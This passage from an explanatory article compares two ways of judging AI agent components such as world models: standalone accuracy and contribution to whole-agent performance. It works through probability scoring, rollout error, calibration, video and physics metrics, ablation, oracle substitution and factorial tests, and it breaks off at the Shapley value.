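# Judging the parts of an AI agent: a component's own accuracy versus its contribution to the whole

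## What are the two ways to judge a part of an agent?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, which partly change the surroundings it faces next. Examples include robots, game-playing programs, self-driving cars and language models that operate a computer. Many agents have a component that represents or predicts the world. A component is a part with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can, in principle, test or replace separately. Engineers can judge such a component by checking its outputs against the facts, or by measuring how well the whole agent acts with the component in place. The two verdicts often differ, even in cases simple enough to describe with two options and four numbers.

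### The agent as a loop

Engineers have drawn agents as loops for decades. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) collects several such schemes, including one that Albus published in 1991 with four functions: sensory processing, world modelling, value judgment and behaviour generation. In a simplified loop, the agent receives an observation and updates its belief state, which is its estimate of the current situation. A world model predicts what would happen next under each available action, and a planner uses those predictions to choose an action. The agent acts, the environment changes, and a new observation arrives. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such a cycle for driving, in which the agent builds a map of possible futures, selects a sequence of actions, carries out only the first one it controls, and then updates its picture of the world.

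Only some of these parts produce outputs that can be true or false. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) gives a small example. A belief-state function produces probabilities. A decision-value function then gives the value 1 to every decision whose corresponding belief is at least 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Finally, a decision function picks a decision with the highest value, with a fixed rule for ties. An observer can compare a belief of 0.7 with how often the thing believed turns out to be true. The 0.5 cut-off can't be checked that way and can only be judged by how well it suits the task. If one kind of mistake became more serious, a different cut-off would work better, even though no fact about the situation had changed.

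Belief states, world models and probability estimators are therefore truth-tracking components, meaning that their outputs should match the facts, while planners and preferences are not. Reward is a mixed case. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) counts a learned model of rewards as part of the world model, along with learned dynamics and a learned distribution of tasks. A reward model can be wrong about whether an action will finish the job, which is a factual question. But whoever sets the task decides how much a finished job is worth compared with a scratched floor.

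### Standalone tests and end-to-end tests

A standalone test scores a component's outputs against the facts, without the rest of the agent. An end-to-end test scores the whole agent on its task. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) runs both on language-model agents. Its standalone test counts how often the predicted next observation exactly matches the real one, after some text cleanup. Its end-to-end test counts how often the agent completes a task within 30 steps, taking the best of five trials.

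Weather forecasters have long had terms for this distinction. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates a forecast's quality, its match with the observations, from its value, the benefit that decision makers get from using it. (It also names a third kind of goodness, consistency, which is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really thinks.) The guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather-research body, gives examples in which quality and value differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet may still be very useful to someone writing the public forecast.

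Tests also differ in where their data come from. In an open-loop test, the component makes predictions on recorded histories, and its predictions do not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the agent acts on the predictions, so they affect the situations it faces next. Open-loop testing is easier because every prediction starts from a correct history. In a closed loop, a bad prediction leads to a bad action, which takes the agent into a situation it may know less about. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that small modelling errors can accumulate this way until control breaks down.

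The term "closed loop" has two senses, which often causes confusion. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean running the agent in the environment and scoring how the task turns out. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that the agent acts on histories generated by the world model itself. *WorldFailBench* (2026) also uses it for an agent acting on generated observations, and compares the resulting failures with those in a simulator or on a physical robot. Running an agent on generated observations is better called a closed-loop rollout inside the model. It shows whether the model stays coherent when fed its own output, but the consequences of the agent's actions are generated by the model rather than by the environment.

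Most standalone tests are open-loop and most end-to-end tests are closed-loop, but either kind of test can be run either way. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, scored simulated decisions about frost protection on weather records from 2021. Recorded data were enough because covering a crop does not change the temperature. They would not be enough for testing a robot that might knock over a cup, because the robot's actions change its surroundings.

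Robotics researchers mostly run one kind of test or the other. Of the 160 benchmarks Jena and colleagues catalogued, 113 score task success in a closed loop, 43 score predictions or generated video in an open loop, and four turn predictions into executed actions and score the result. They conclude that existing benchmarks cannot show whether world models help robots at all. For this reason, *World-in-World* (2025), one of the four, uses task success as its primary measure.

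### Two scores for a probability

Standalone tests of probability estimates usually rely on the Brier score or on log-likelihood. Take an event that either happens ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), and a forecast $q$ of the probability that it happens. The Brier score is $(q-y)^2$, averaged over many events, and lower is better. If the event's true probability is $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

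The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the squared error against the true probability, which a better model can reduce.

Log-likelihood is the sum, over all events, of the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. The log score is the same number with a minus sign in front, so lower is better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a forecast gives success a probability of 0.90 and the result is a failure, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score is 2.30. If the forecast was 1, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

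### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes, and cares only about arriving. Route A succeeds with probability 0.60 and Route B with probability 0.50. The agent's planner takes whichever route has the higher predicted probability. Engineers have two candidate models for it. (Route C comes in later.)

| Option | True probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
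| Route A | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Route B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Route C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model 1 is off by 0.06 on each of the first two probabilities, so its mean squared error is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$. Model 2 is off by 0.30 on each, so its mean squared error is 0.09, 25 times as large. In practice the engineers would have only outcomes to go on, but with enough trips on both routes they would still find Model 1 more accurate. The expected Brier scores are about 0.249 for Model 1 and 0.335 for Model 2, and the expected log scores are about 0.690 and 0.950. Model 2 does worse on both than a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question.

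With Model 1, the agent's planner compares 0.54 for Route A with 0.56 for Route B and takes Route B, which succeeds half the time. With Model 2, it compares 0.90 with 0.20 and takes Route A, which succeeds 60% of the time. The agent does better with Model 2, even though that model is much less accurate. Model 1's errors are small, but it underestimates Route A and overestimates Route B by a total of 0.12, which is more than the true gap of 0.10, so the planner picks the worse route. Model 2's much larger errors widen the gap and leave the routes in the correct order.

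Then a third route, Route C, opens. It succeeds with probability 0.70, and both models predict this correctly. With Model 1, the planner takes Route C and succeeds 70% of the time. With Model 2, it still takes Route A, because the model overestimates that route's chance of success at 0.90, and it still succeeds 60% of the time. Model 1 is now more useful than Model 2, the reverse of before, although neither model's earlier predictions have changed.

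Which model gives the better agent depends on Route C's probability of success, $t$, which both models know. Model 2 gives the better agent when $t$ is below 0.60, and Model 1 does when $t$ is between 0.60 and 0.90, including at 0.70. Above 0.90, both agents take Route C and do equally well.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from betting. An event has a true probability of 0.6, and a contract that pays 1 if it happens costs 0.50. A forecast of 0.45 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.90 (0.2625 against 0.33), but it leads the bettor to bet against the event and lose 0.10 per contract on average. The forecast of 0.90 leads to an average gain of 0.10. The paper's data from 1,367 real events provide weak evidence of the same reversal. Among five language models highlighted in the paper, Grok-4 came second by Brier score and fourth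 by market return, but the error margins overlap, and GPT-5 came first on both.

### What each verdict is relative to

A model's accuracy depends on the questions used to test it. Model 1 is more accurate about how likely each route is to succeed. But Model 2 is right about which of A and B is better, an equally factual question, and Model 1 is wrong. Each model gets two of the three possible comparisons between routes right. Model 1 misorders the two routes that the agent no longer needs, and Model 2 misorders the top two.

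A forecaster's score also depends on which of its predictions get tested. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a forecaster that gives one action a 0.20 chance of success and another 0.25. The agent takes the second, and 0.25 turns out to be correct. The first action was actually better, but the agent never tries it, so the error never shows up in the forecaster's score.

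A model's usefulness depends on the task and the planner. Adding Route C changed the task, but changing the planner can also change how useful a model is. Suppose the planner sends out a scout whenever its two best predictions are within 0.05 of each other, and the scout reliably finds the better route. With only Routes A and B open, Model 1 now also leads the planner to Route A, so its only remaining disadvantage is that the planner has to send the scout.

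A standalone score is not neutral between tasks. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates a result known since the 1970s, that a scoring rule is proper if and only if some decision problem gives rise to it. For squared error, one such problem is a choice between a route with true success probability $p$, which the agent forecasts as $q$, and an alternative whose success probability $t$ the agent knows exactly, with $t$ equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent chooses wrongly only when $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and then it loses $|t-p|$. Its average loss is the area of a triangle, $(q-p)^2/2$. On that task Model 1 is 25 times better than Model 2, as the squared errors indicate. The Brier score therefore measures usefulness for an agent that might face any alternative, but it can mislead about an agent that faces the same two routes every day. Waghmare and Ziegel add that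 different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to suit the use.

### Three decisions

People consult these standards for three different purposes, and an answer for one does not carry over to the others.

One purpose of judging a component is to decide how to train it. Accuracy is the usual target because every recorded step supplies a right answer, and minimising the log score is the same as the classical method of maximum likelihood. Whole-agent success gives a sparser signal, which is expensive to collect on a physical robot. But training for accuracy creates what researchers call objective mismatch, a gap between the training objective and the performance it should serve. Raeth and Ludwig suggest training weather models directly on the cost function of the person who will use the forecast. However, a score based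 only on task success gives the top score to any forecast that leads to the right action. If the true probabilities for two routes are 0.60 and 0.50, predictions of 0.90 and 0.20 would score just as well. For its own example, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The best forecast then both leads to the right action and states the correct probability for it.

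Another purpose is to choose between finished versions. Raeth and Ludwig compared a conventional European forecasting system with a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. The two had nearly the same standalone accuracy when forecasting temperature 15 days ahead. Using the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but up to 11% higher for crops that suffer at milder temperatures. Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost functions, using plausible values, so these figures are not actual losses. In a third task, selling wind power in advance, the two models differed little in either standalone accuracy or value for the task. Raeth and Ludwig guess that this is because selling wind power requires decisions across the whole range of wind speeds, so errors anywhere count about equally. If they are right, general accuracy is a reasonable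 guide when the task is broad or still unknown, but a poor one when the task depends on a single threshold.

The remaining purpose is to decide what to claim. Yu and colleagues list six different claims that papers make when they call something a "world model", including that it predicts realistic futures, that it ranks candidate policies correctly, and that planning with it improves an agent. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support another. They want developers to state the task family, the kind of agent, the form of its actions, the time horizon and the intended use before anyone picks a measure. Good end-to-end results are not enough to establish a claim about the world model, because they also depend on the reward model, the planner and the training data.

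Model 2 illustrates the danger. With this model, the agent picks the better of Routes A and B, but the model does not give good estimates of the chance of success. Somebody who trusted the 0.90 and sent an irreplaceable cargo down Route A would have a 40% chance of losing it.

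## How is a predictive component tested by itself?

The easiest standalone tests require the component to predict only the next moment. Harder ones require it to predict a long sequence of moments, state correctly how uncertain each prediction is, or make predictions that agree with physics and logic.

### One-step error and likelihood

Before training begins, the tester sets aside some recorded experience, known as held-out data. For each recorded step, the model receives the true state and the agent's action and predicts the next state, which the tester compares with the state that actually followed. Each prediction starts from the true recorded state, not from the model's previous prediction. If the model outputs a single state, the usual score is the mean squared error. If it outputs a probability distribution, the score can be the log-likelihood of the state that followed.

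A small one-step error doesn't always mean that a model predicts well. A robot's sensors may take 50 readings a second, and so little changes between readings that a model that always predicts no change can also have a small error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, therefore compares learned models with three trivial ones. One repeats the last state, one repeats an earlier pattern, and one always predicts the average state from the training data.

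Many world models are harder to test because they predict only an internal encoding of the next observation. They also learn this encoding, and some encodings are easier to predict than others. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, trained some models on prediction error alone and others with an added penalty for encodings that vary too little. After ten steps, the first group's error was 8.36 times lower. But their encodings varied mostly along a few directions, which may have made them easy to predict, so the lower error doesn't show that they were better models of the world.

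### Rollout error

An agent that plans ahead needs predictions for more than one step. To predict the second step, the model has to use its own first prediction as input, including any error in it. A rollout test reproduces this by giving the model a true starting state, or a short run of true states, and the recorded actions. The model predicts the whole sequence without correction, and the tester compares each predicted state with the recorded one.

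Suppose that each step adds at most $\epsilon$ of new error and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $\epsilon H$ if $L=1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the same rate of growth. With a one-step error of 1 mm, the limits are as follows.

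| Steps predicted | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1,164 mm |

The one-step test gives the same result in all three columns, but after 50 steps (one second for the robot above), the error could be a centimetre or more than a metre, depending on the column. These are worst cases, since errors in different directions partly cancel out.

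Whether prediction errors keep growing depends heavily on the system being predicted. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained one-step models on simple simulated systems whose stability they could adjust. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it became too large to plot. The system's dynamics affected long-term error more than the type of model did. One-step error is therefore a better guide to long-term error for a machine that settles by itself than for one that has to keep its balance.

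The way engineers train a model also affects its accuracy over many steps, and a test of one-step error can miss the difference. Singh rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, and trained one version on single steps and another on its own rollouts. At one step, the single-step version was slightly more accurate, though only on six of the ten recordings. At 368 steps, or about seven seconds, its error was 5.9 times the other version's, and it was less accurate on all ten. On the two recordings where Singh also ran the trivial models, it did worse than always predicting the average state.

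Rollout error can also mislead. Yu and colleagues point out that when chance plays a part, a model can lose points for predicting a plausible future that did not occur. The result also depends on how testers summarise many errors in one number. In *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026), the same model received wrong values for mass and thrust, too high in one condition and too low in the other. The condition with the higher median error was not the one with the largest errors.

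### Calibration

Some models also output an estimate of their uncertainty, which testers can check against actual outcomes. For yes-or-no events, they collect all the forecasts close to, say, 0.7 and see whether about 70% of those events happened. Expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across all ranges of forecasts, and maximum calibration error is the largest gap. For a quantity such as position, the model outputs a predicted value and a standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time, and within two about 95%.

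Testers can turn a video prediction into a yes-or-no event by asking whether its error stays below a chosen limit. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) did this for video models of robot arms and found that its method gave well-calibrated confidence estimates.

Calibration matters most when a planner relies on the stated uncertainty. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes a robot that plans its path so that the region predicted to have a 90% chance of containing its future position never touches an obstacle. If that region is too small, the robot may hit something on a path that looked safe, and if it is too large, the robot may be too cautious to finish its task.

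Singh tested a follow-up to the Robotic World Model that uses five predictors and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. At 100 steps, predictions with more disagreement tended to have larger errors (rank correlation 0.90), but the true value fell within one standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, against the expected 68%. After every step, the software gave all five predictors the average of their predictions as the next input, so they could not drift apart even when the average drifted away from the truth. When each predictor continued from its own output, the figure rose to only 33%. The five also share part of one network, which limits how much they can disagree, and even at one step their errors were larger than their disagreement implied. A planner could still use the released model to pick the least uncertain of several plans, but not to decide how far to stay from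 a wall. Singh did not train a robot policy with the model, so the effect on a robot's performance is unknown.

Each predictor also stated a standard deviation of its own, $\sigma$, which training drove towards zero. The training procedure drew a random sample around the predicted value $\mu$ and penalised its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average that penalty is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

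which is always smallest when $\sigma=0$, however inaccurate $\mu$ may be. Training on log-likelihood would have made false certainty expensive. The software used these values only for analysis, but they show how a badly chosen loss can ruin a model's uncertainty estimates while its predictions improve.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be no help in choosing between options. In the earlier example with two routes, suppose a model predicts a 0.55 chance of success for both, and travellers use them equally often. Overall, 55% of trips succeed, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score is 0.2475, slightly better than Model 1's. But because its prediction is the same for both routes, the agent can't use it to pick the better one.

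### Video quality

Many recent world models output video, which requires different scores. Two older scores, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM), compare each generated frame with the recorded frame. PSNR is based on the squared error of the pixels, and SSIM on changes in visible structure. Both require a recording, and neither measures whether the frames form a believable sequence.

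In *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues proposed Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) to deal with these problems. The tester runs a set of real videos and a set of generated ones through a neural network that recognises human actions, and records the network's outputs for each video. The score is a distance between the two sets of outputs, calculated from their averages and patterns of variation, and a lower score is better. FVD responds to scrambled frames as well as blurred ones, and it works even when no single recording is the right answer. Unterthiner and colleagues found that it agreed well with human judgements, which made it a convenient substitute for paying people to watch thousands of clips.

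FVD has weaknesses even as a measure of realism. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found that it barely detects content that repeats unrealistically over time. The paper also warns that small differences in implementation, even in image compression, can make scores from different papers impossible to compare. A more basic problem for an agent is that FVD compares whole collections of videos, so a model can score well by producing typical videos of the wrong events. If a robot grips a cup too loosely and drops it, a video of the cup rising smoothly is a bad prediction, but it may look just like the real videos of successful lifts.

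### Physical and logical consistency

Tests of physical consistency measure how objects move in a generated video and check whether that motion obeys physical laws. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, give a video model a starting image and a description of an experiment, such as throwing a ball at 45 degrees. Software then tracks the objects in the video. Without air resistance, the ball's greatest height should be a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, at any speed or scale, so the test needs no reference recording. *Principia* (2026) similarly avoids having to estimate mass or scale by comparing two moving objects in the same video, but warns that a slight difference in how the objects start can look like a violation of physics.

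Gao and colleagues tested eight models on 40 such tasks. The best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored from 93 to 99 on water levelling out in connected vessels. On free fall, every video passed a preliminary check for visual coherence, but the average score was 26.61. Coherence alone contributes 12 to 15 of those points, which implies an average physics score of about 14 to 17 out of 100. The measuring software probably didn't cause the low scores, because animations drawn to obey the correct laws averaged 97.53.

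Testers have to extract such measurements from pixels because few video models provide anything else. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 papers that presented world models and found only six whose models let users query the state or physical properties of objects while the model is running.

Forecasts in words and numbers can be tested for logical consistency. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models sets of related questions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, the guaranteed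 profit is about 0.01 in their units, which is their threshold for failing the check.

Consistency checks can test forecasts about 2028 today, because they don't require waiting for the outcomes. Some of the checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, correlated above 0.9 with accuracy as measured by the Brier score, but others were of little use for judging accuracy. A forecaster can also easily be consistent without knowing anything, for instance by answering 0.5 to every question and its opposite. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, the answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

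### Predicting the effect of a different action

A model can do well on recorded data without learning what actions do. Suppose the driver brakes in every recording of a car approaching a red light. A model can correctly predict that the car will stop while ignoring the brake pedal. If a planner then uses the model to simulate not braking, the model may still predict a stop.

Yu and colleagues call the two kinds of prediction observational and interventional. An observational prediction gives the probability of a future after a certain history, $P(\text{future}\mid\text{history})$. An interventional prediction gives the probability of that future if, after the same history, the agent were made to take a particular action, regardless of what it would normally have done, $P(\text{future}\mid\text{history}, do(\text{action}))$. A planner needs interventional predictions. Recorded data can supply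 them only if the data include the alternative actions and no hidden factor influenced both the choice of action and the result.

In a more direct test, the tester restores the same starting state several times, takes a different action each time, and checks whether the model's predictions change in the same way as the actual outcomes. A simulator can restore a state exactly. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest approximating this by resetting objects on a table.

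Subramanian tested a predictive model in a simulator of soft objects by making exact copies of a state and applying a different force to each. In 41.5% of pairs, the object moved slightly differently but the images one step later were identical, so there was no visible difference to predict. Among 579 pairs with clearly visible differences, the median change in the model's prediction was about 0.5% of the correct change in one training run and 2% in another, measured as squared distance. Disturbing the model's encoding of the current state by a matching amount changed its output far more, so the model wasn't simply unresponsive.

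Ordinary prediction error barely showed the problem. Across four training runs, replacing the true action with a wrong one changed the error by no more than 0.04%. Actions in this simulator had very small immediate effects, so ignoring them added little to a model's error. Stronger actions might have produced a different result. But small effects can add up over a long plan, and a planner cannot compare actions if the model predicts the same result for all of them.

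A model can also respond to actions in the wrong way. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video, on a simulated running robot. Vakalis first checked that the robot's speed could be recovered from the model's encoding of the present, then compared the real and predicted effects of several actions on speed five steps later. All three versions were less accurate than a prediction of no effect. Their encodings changed in broadly the right direction overall, so a general error score might have looked fine, but the part relating to speed changed in the wrong direction and by too much. The measurement was rough, since even the real outcomes allowed only a weak estimate of the effects. The failure is not universal. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, did about as well as a prediction of no effect, and two of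 three LeWorldModel versions did better than that on a task with a robotic finger.

### The SmallWorld benchmark

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *SmallWorlds* for testing world models separately. Researchers usually train a world model on a particular agent's experience, use it to predict a few steps ahead, and judge it by the reward the agent earns. Li and colleagues object that the result then depends on the learning algorithm and on how good the agent already was. They write that the model's own abilities, such as making stable predictions and respecting physical laws, remain "largely unexamined".

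SmallWorld, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has no rewards. It contains ten simulated physics tasks, each built around a simple kind of motion, such as a falling ball, a pendulum or a spinning top, plus a task about how points appear to a moving camera. The models receive the complete physical state, so their errors can't be due to hidden information. All models train on the same randomly collected episodes. The researchers also applied the method to existing environments, including Atari games and Go. In each test, a model sees 10 true steps and then predicts the next 90 from the actions alone.

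They compared four designs, and none won everywhere. MoSim, which learns equations for how the state changes, had a mean squared error of about 0.0000001 on steady rotation, against 0.0012 for a diffusion model, 0.023 for a transformer and 0.084 for the recurrent model from DreamerV3, a well-known reinforcement-learning system. On the Atari game Pong, MoSim came last with an error of 2,684, while the diffusion model came first with 333. Li and colleagues suggest that MoSim suits smooth physical motion but not the abrupt changes of a video game. (Three of the five had also helped to create MoSim.)

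The order could also depend on the length of the rollout. MoSim's errors started low but grew exponentially as the rollout lengthened, which Li and colleagues attribute to the fact that it predicts each state from only the previous one. On the spinning top, errors eventually fell, probably because the top came to rest and became easy to predict.

An agent's total reward would not have revealed these patterns. But SmallWorld runs no agent, so it cannot show whether the more accurate models would lead to better decisions. Its clean, fully visible worlds also leave out much of what makes prediction hard for a robot with a camera.

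### Practical advantages and the choice of test data

Standalone tests need few resources. Singh trained and tested every model on two processor cores, using 200 seconds of recordings and no robot. The tests are also easy to repeat, because every model can be tested on exactly the same data. Subramanian replayed 2,000 simulated episodes and reproduced all 393 million recorded pixel values.

When something goes wrong, separate testing makes the cause easier to find. Singh could trace part of the five predictors' false confidence to the averaging of their predictions after every step. The robot's overall performance alone would not have shown whether the fault lay there or in the planner, the rewards or the motors. The tests also don't depend on a particular goal, so engineers can reuse the results when the same model serves several tasks. Separate testing requires access to the component's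 inputs and outputs, which is harder to get when the world model is part of a larger network.

The main weakness is that every score is an average over a set of situations that somebody has to choose. Suppose a model's error is 1 cm in ordinary situations and 20 cm in unusual ones. If unusual situations make up 1% of the test data, the average error is 1.19 cm. If an agent using the same model spends half its time in them, the average error is 10.5 cm. SmallWorld's random episodes don't favour any particular agent, but random actions may rarely reach the situations in which a skilled agent spends its time.

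Uncertainty estimates may not solve this problem, because they can fail in the same places. In a study of DreamerV3, Vakalis found that disagreement among several predictors indicated where the errors were largest, but only in situations close to the training data.

Yu and colleagues therefore recommend adding test data from agents of different abilities, agents that behave unlike those in the training data, and agents trained inside the world model. *Same World, Different Knowledge* measures each model's error both on a common set of trajectories and on the trajectories that result when an agent uses that model. The common set makes the comparison fairer because it tests every model on equally difficult situations. The second set shows how accurate each model is in the situations the agent actually reaches, but collecting it requires running the agent.

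## How is a component's contribution to the whole agent measured?

To measure a component's contribution, engineers run the agent with the component and again with an alternative, then compare the end-to-end scores. They need the comparison because each score measures the whole agent, and a single run can't show how much of it is due to any one part. The alternative can be a rival component, a perfect version of the component, or no component, and the measured contribution depends on which they choose.

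### Swapping components

The simplest test swaps one component and keeps everything else the same. To compare two world models, the tester runs each with the same planner, tasks, starting positions and computing budget. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the world models or how well each one suits that planner.

Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, ran such a test on a simulated table, where a robot had to push one of three objects to within 5 cm of a goal. Before each move, the planner tried 256 action sequences in the world model and refined the best ones over three rounds. A "dense" world model predicted a new position for every object at every step. A "sparse" one first predicted which objects would move and left the others where they were. The robot succeeded in 23% of episodes with the sparse model and in none with the dense model.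 Random actions succeeded in 15%, which was not significantly different from the sparse model's result. The swap shows that the sparse model is better than the dense one, but not that it is useful for planning. In an earlier attempt, both models had scored zero because the planner applied them to situations unlike their training data.

Swapping a component is a fair test of its contribution only if the rest of the agent stays the same. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *stable-worldmodel* that at least five recent projects wrote their own versions of one popular planning algorithm, the cross-entropy method. When two such projects report different success rates, the difference may come from the planner's code. Maes and colleagues therefore offer a shared platform with one tested version of each planner that works with any suitable world model.

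Using the same planner for every model can also be unfair. *HaM-World* (2026) let each system keep its own planner because the planner in TD-MPC2, a rival system, was tuned to that system's internal encoding. The paper therefore compared whole systems. It is also hard to change only the planner when the agent collects its own training data. When *HaM-World* retrained its system with a different planner, the average return on a simulated running robot fell from 184 to 166, but the new planner had also changed the data that the world model learned from.

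Testers can check whether a result depends on the planner by repeating the swap with several planners. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) did this with world models whose prediction errors differed, and found that the models led to equivalent rewards under every planner. It used an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, because an ordinary test can miss a real difference if there are too few runs.

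### Ablation

Ablation means removing or disabling a component to see how the whole changes. The tester runs the full agent, disables one part, runs the agent again on the same tasks, and subtracts. In the notation of Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, the contribution of component $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \Phi(\mathcal{H}) - \Phi(\mathcal{H}_{-i}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the end-to-end score, $\mathcal{H}$ is the full system and $\mathcal{H}_{-i}$ is the system with that component removed or replaced by something neutral.

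Finding a neutral replacement for a component can be difficult. If a language-model agent works better with a written plan, the plan's advice may have helped, or the agent may have responded to the longer prompt. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used a placebo to separate these explanations. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, some agents received a plan for the task and others received shuffled text from the shop's policies with the same number of words. Over 265 matched comparisons, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The shuffled text did no detectable harm compared with no text, so the gain probably came from the content of the plans.

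The result of an ablation also depends on what the tester scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a verifier that reads the last few messages after the agent has finished and decides whether to accept the result. The verifier runs too late to change the success rate, but it rejected 83 of 137 failed attempts, along with 16 of 92 successful ones. It is worth more than the plans only to a shop that loses a lot when it accepts a failed attempt.

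Many studies add parts one at a time instead of removing them from a finished agent. Jung and Son did this with a version of Battleship in which reports of hits and misses are sometimes wrong. Their simplest agent tracked the probable positions of the ships and fired at the most likely square. It won 50.0% of 54 games. Adding a planning layer, which chose shots and questions by how much they should narrow down the possibilities, raised the win rate to 74.1%. Adding a reflection layer on top of that, which revises the agent's approach when its predictions go wrong, lowered it to 55.6%.

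Most of that 18.5-point drop probably came from differences between the programs other than reflection, because the program with the reflection layer won 57.4% of its games when reflection was switched off. The program with the reflection layer asked 8.0 questions per game, against 11.9 for the planning agent. Every version included the belief tracker, so the comparison doesn't show how much it contributed.

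Jung and Son could separate the layers because each was a distinct piece of code. But many language-model agents update beliefs, plan and reflect in response to a single prompt. Deleting the instruction to plan may also change how the model reflects, in which case the difference in score isn't due to planning alone.

### Oracle substitution

Ablation measures what the agent would lose without a component. To measure what the agent could gain from a better one, the tester can replace the component with a perfect version, a method called oracle substitution. This is often possible in a simulator because the right answers are available. If the agent's score barely changes, improving that component further is unlikely to help until something else improves.

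When Thakkar and colleagues replaced their learned world models with the simulator itself, the same planner succeeded in every episode. The planner was therefore good enough for this task, and the learned world models were limiting the agent's performance. They also used an oracle to give the sparse model the correct list of objects that would move, but its predictions for those objects hardly improved. Further work would therefore be useful on predicting how far and in which direction the objects move.

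An agent with one perfect component usually still makes mistakes. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) cites a test in which 17 language models received the correct current facts about a user but scored only 81.6% to 96.5%. The paper's own experiments also gave agents the list of tools to use, their order, and where to find the information each tool needed. Scores on questions about remembered facts then reached 100%, but the larger gains came on tasks that involved using tools or producing documents. Much of the remaining error on those tasks had therefore arisen after the agent received the right memories.

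The result is a limit for the current agent. A perfect simulator adds little if the agent rarely uses it, but the same simulator might be very valuable if engineers changed the planner.

### Testing every combination

Swaps and ablations change one part of one particular agent. A full factorial test runs the agent with every combination of parts, which shows how the effect of each part depends on the others. For example, an agent could be tested with a learned world model, a planner, both or neither. Without a planner, it follows a fixed routine. If it has a planner but no learned world model, the planner uses a crude rule of thumb.

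| Parts present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| World model only | 0.20 |
| Planner only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Removing the world model from the full agent lowers success by 0.30. Adding it to an agent with neither a world model nor a planner gains nothing, because that agent's fixed routine doesn't use its predictions. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the world model's contribution with the planner present and the second without it. Ablation losses also can't be added up. Removing the planner lowers success by 0.40, so the two losses sum to 0.70, although the parts together raise success by only 0.40.

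The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total gain so that the shares do add up. It considers every order in which the parts could join the agent, records how much the score changes when a given part joins, and averages the changes. For a set $N$ of parts,

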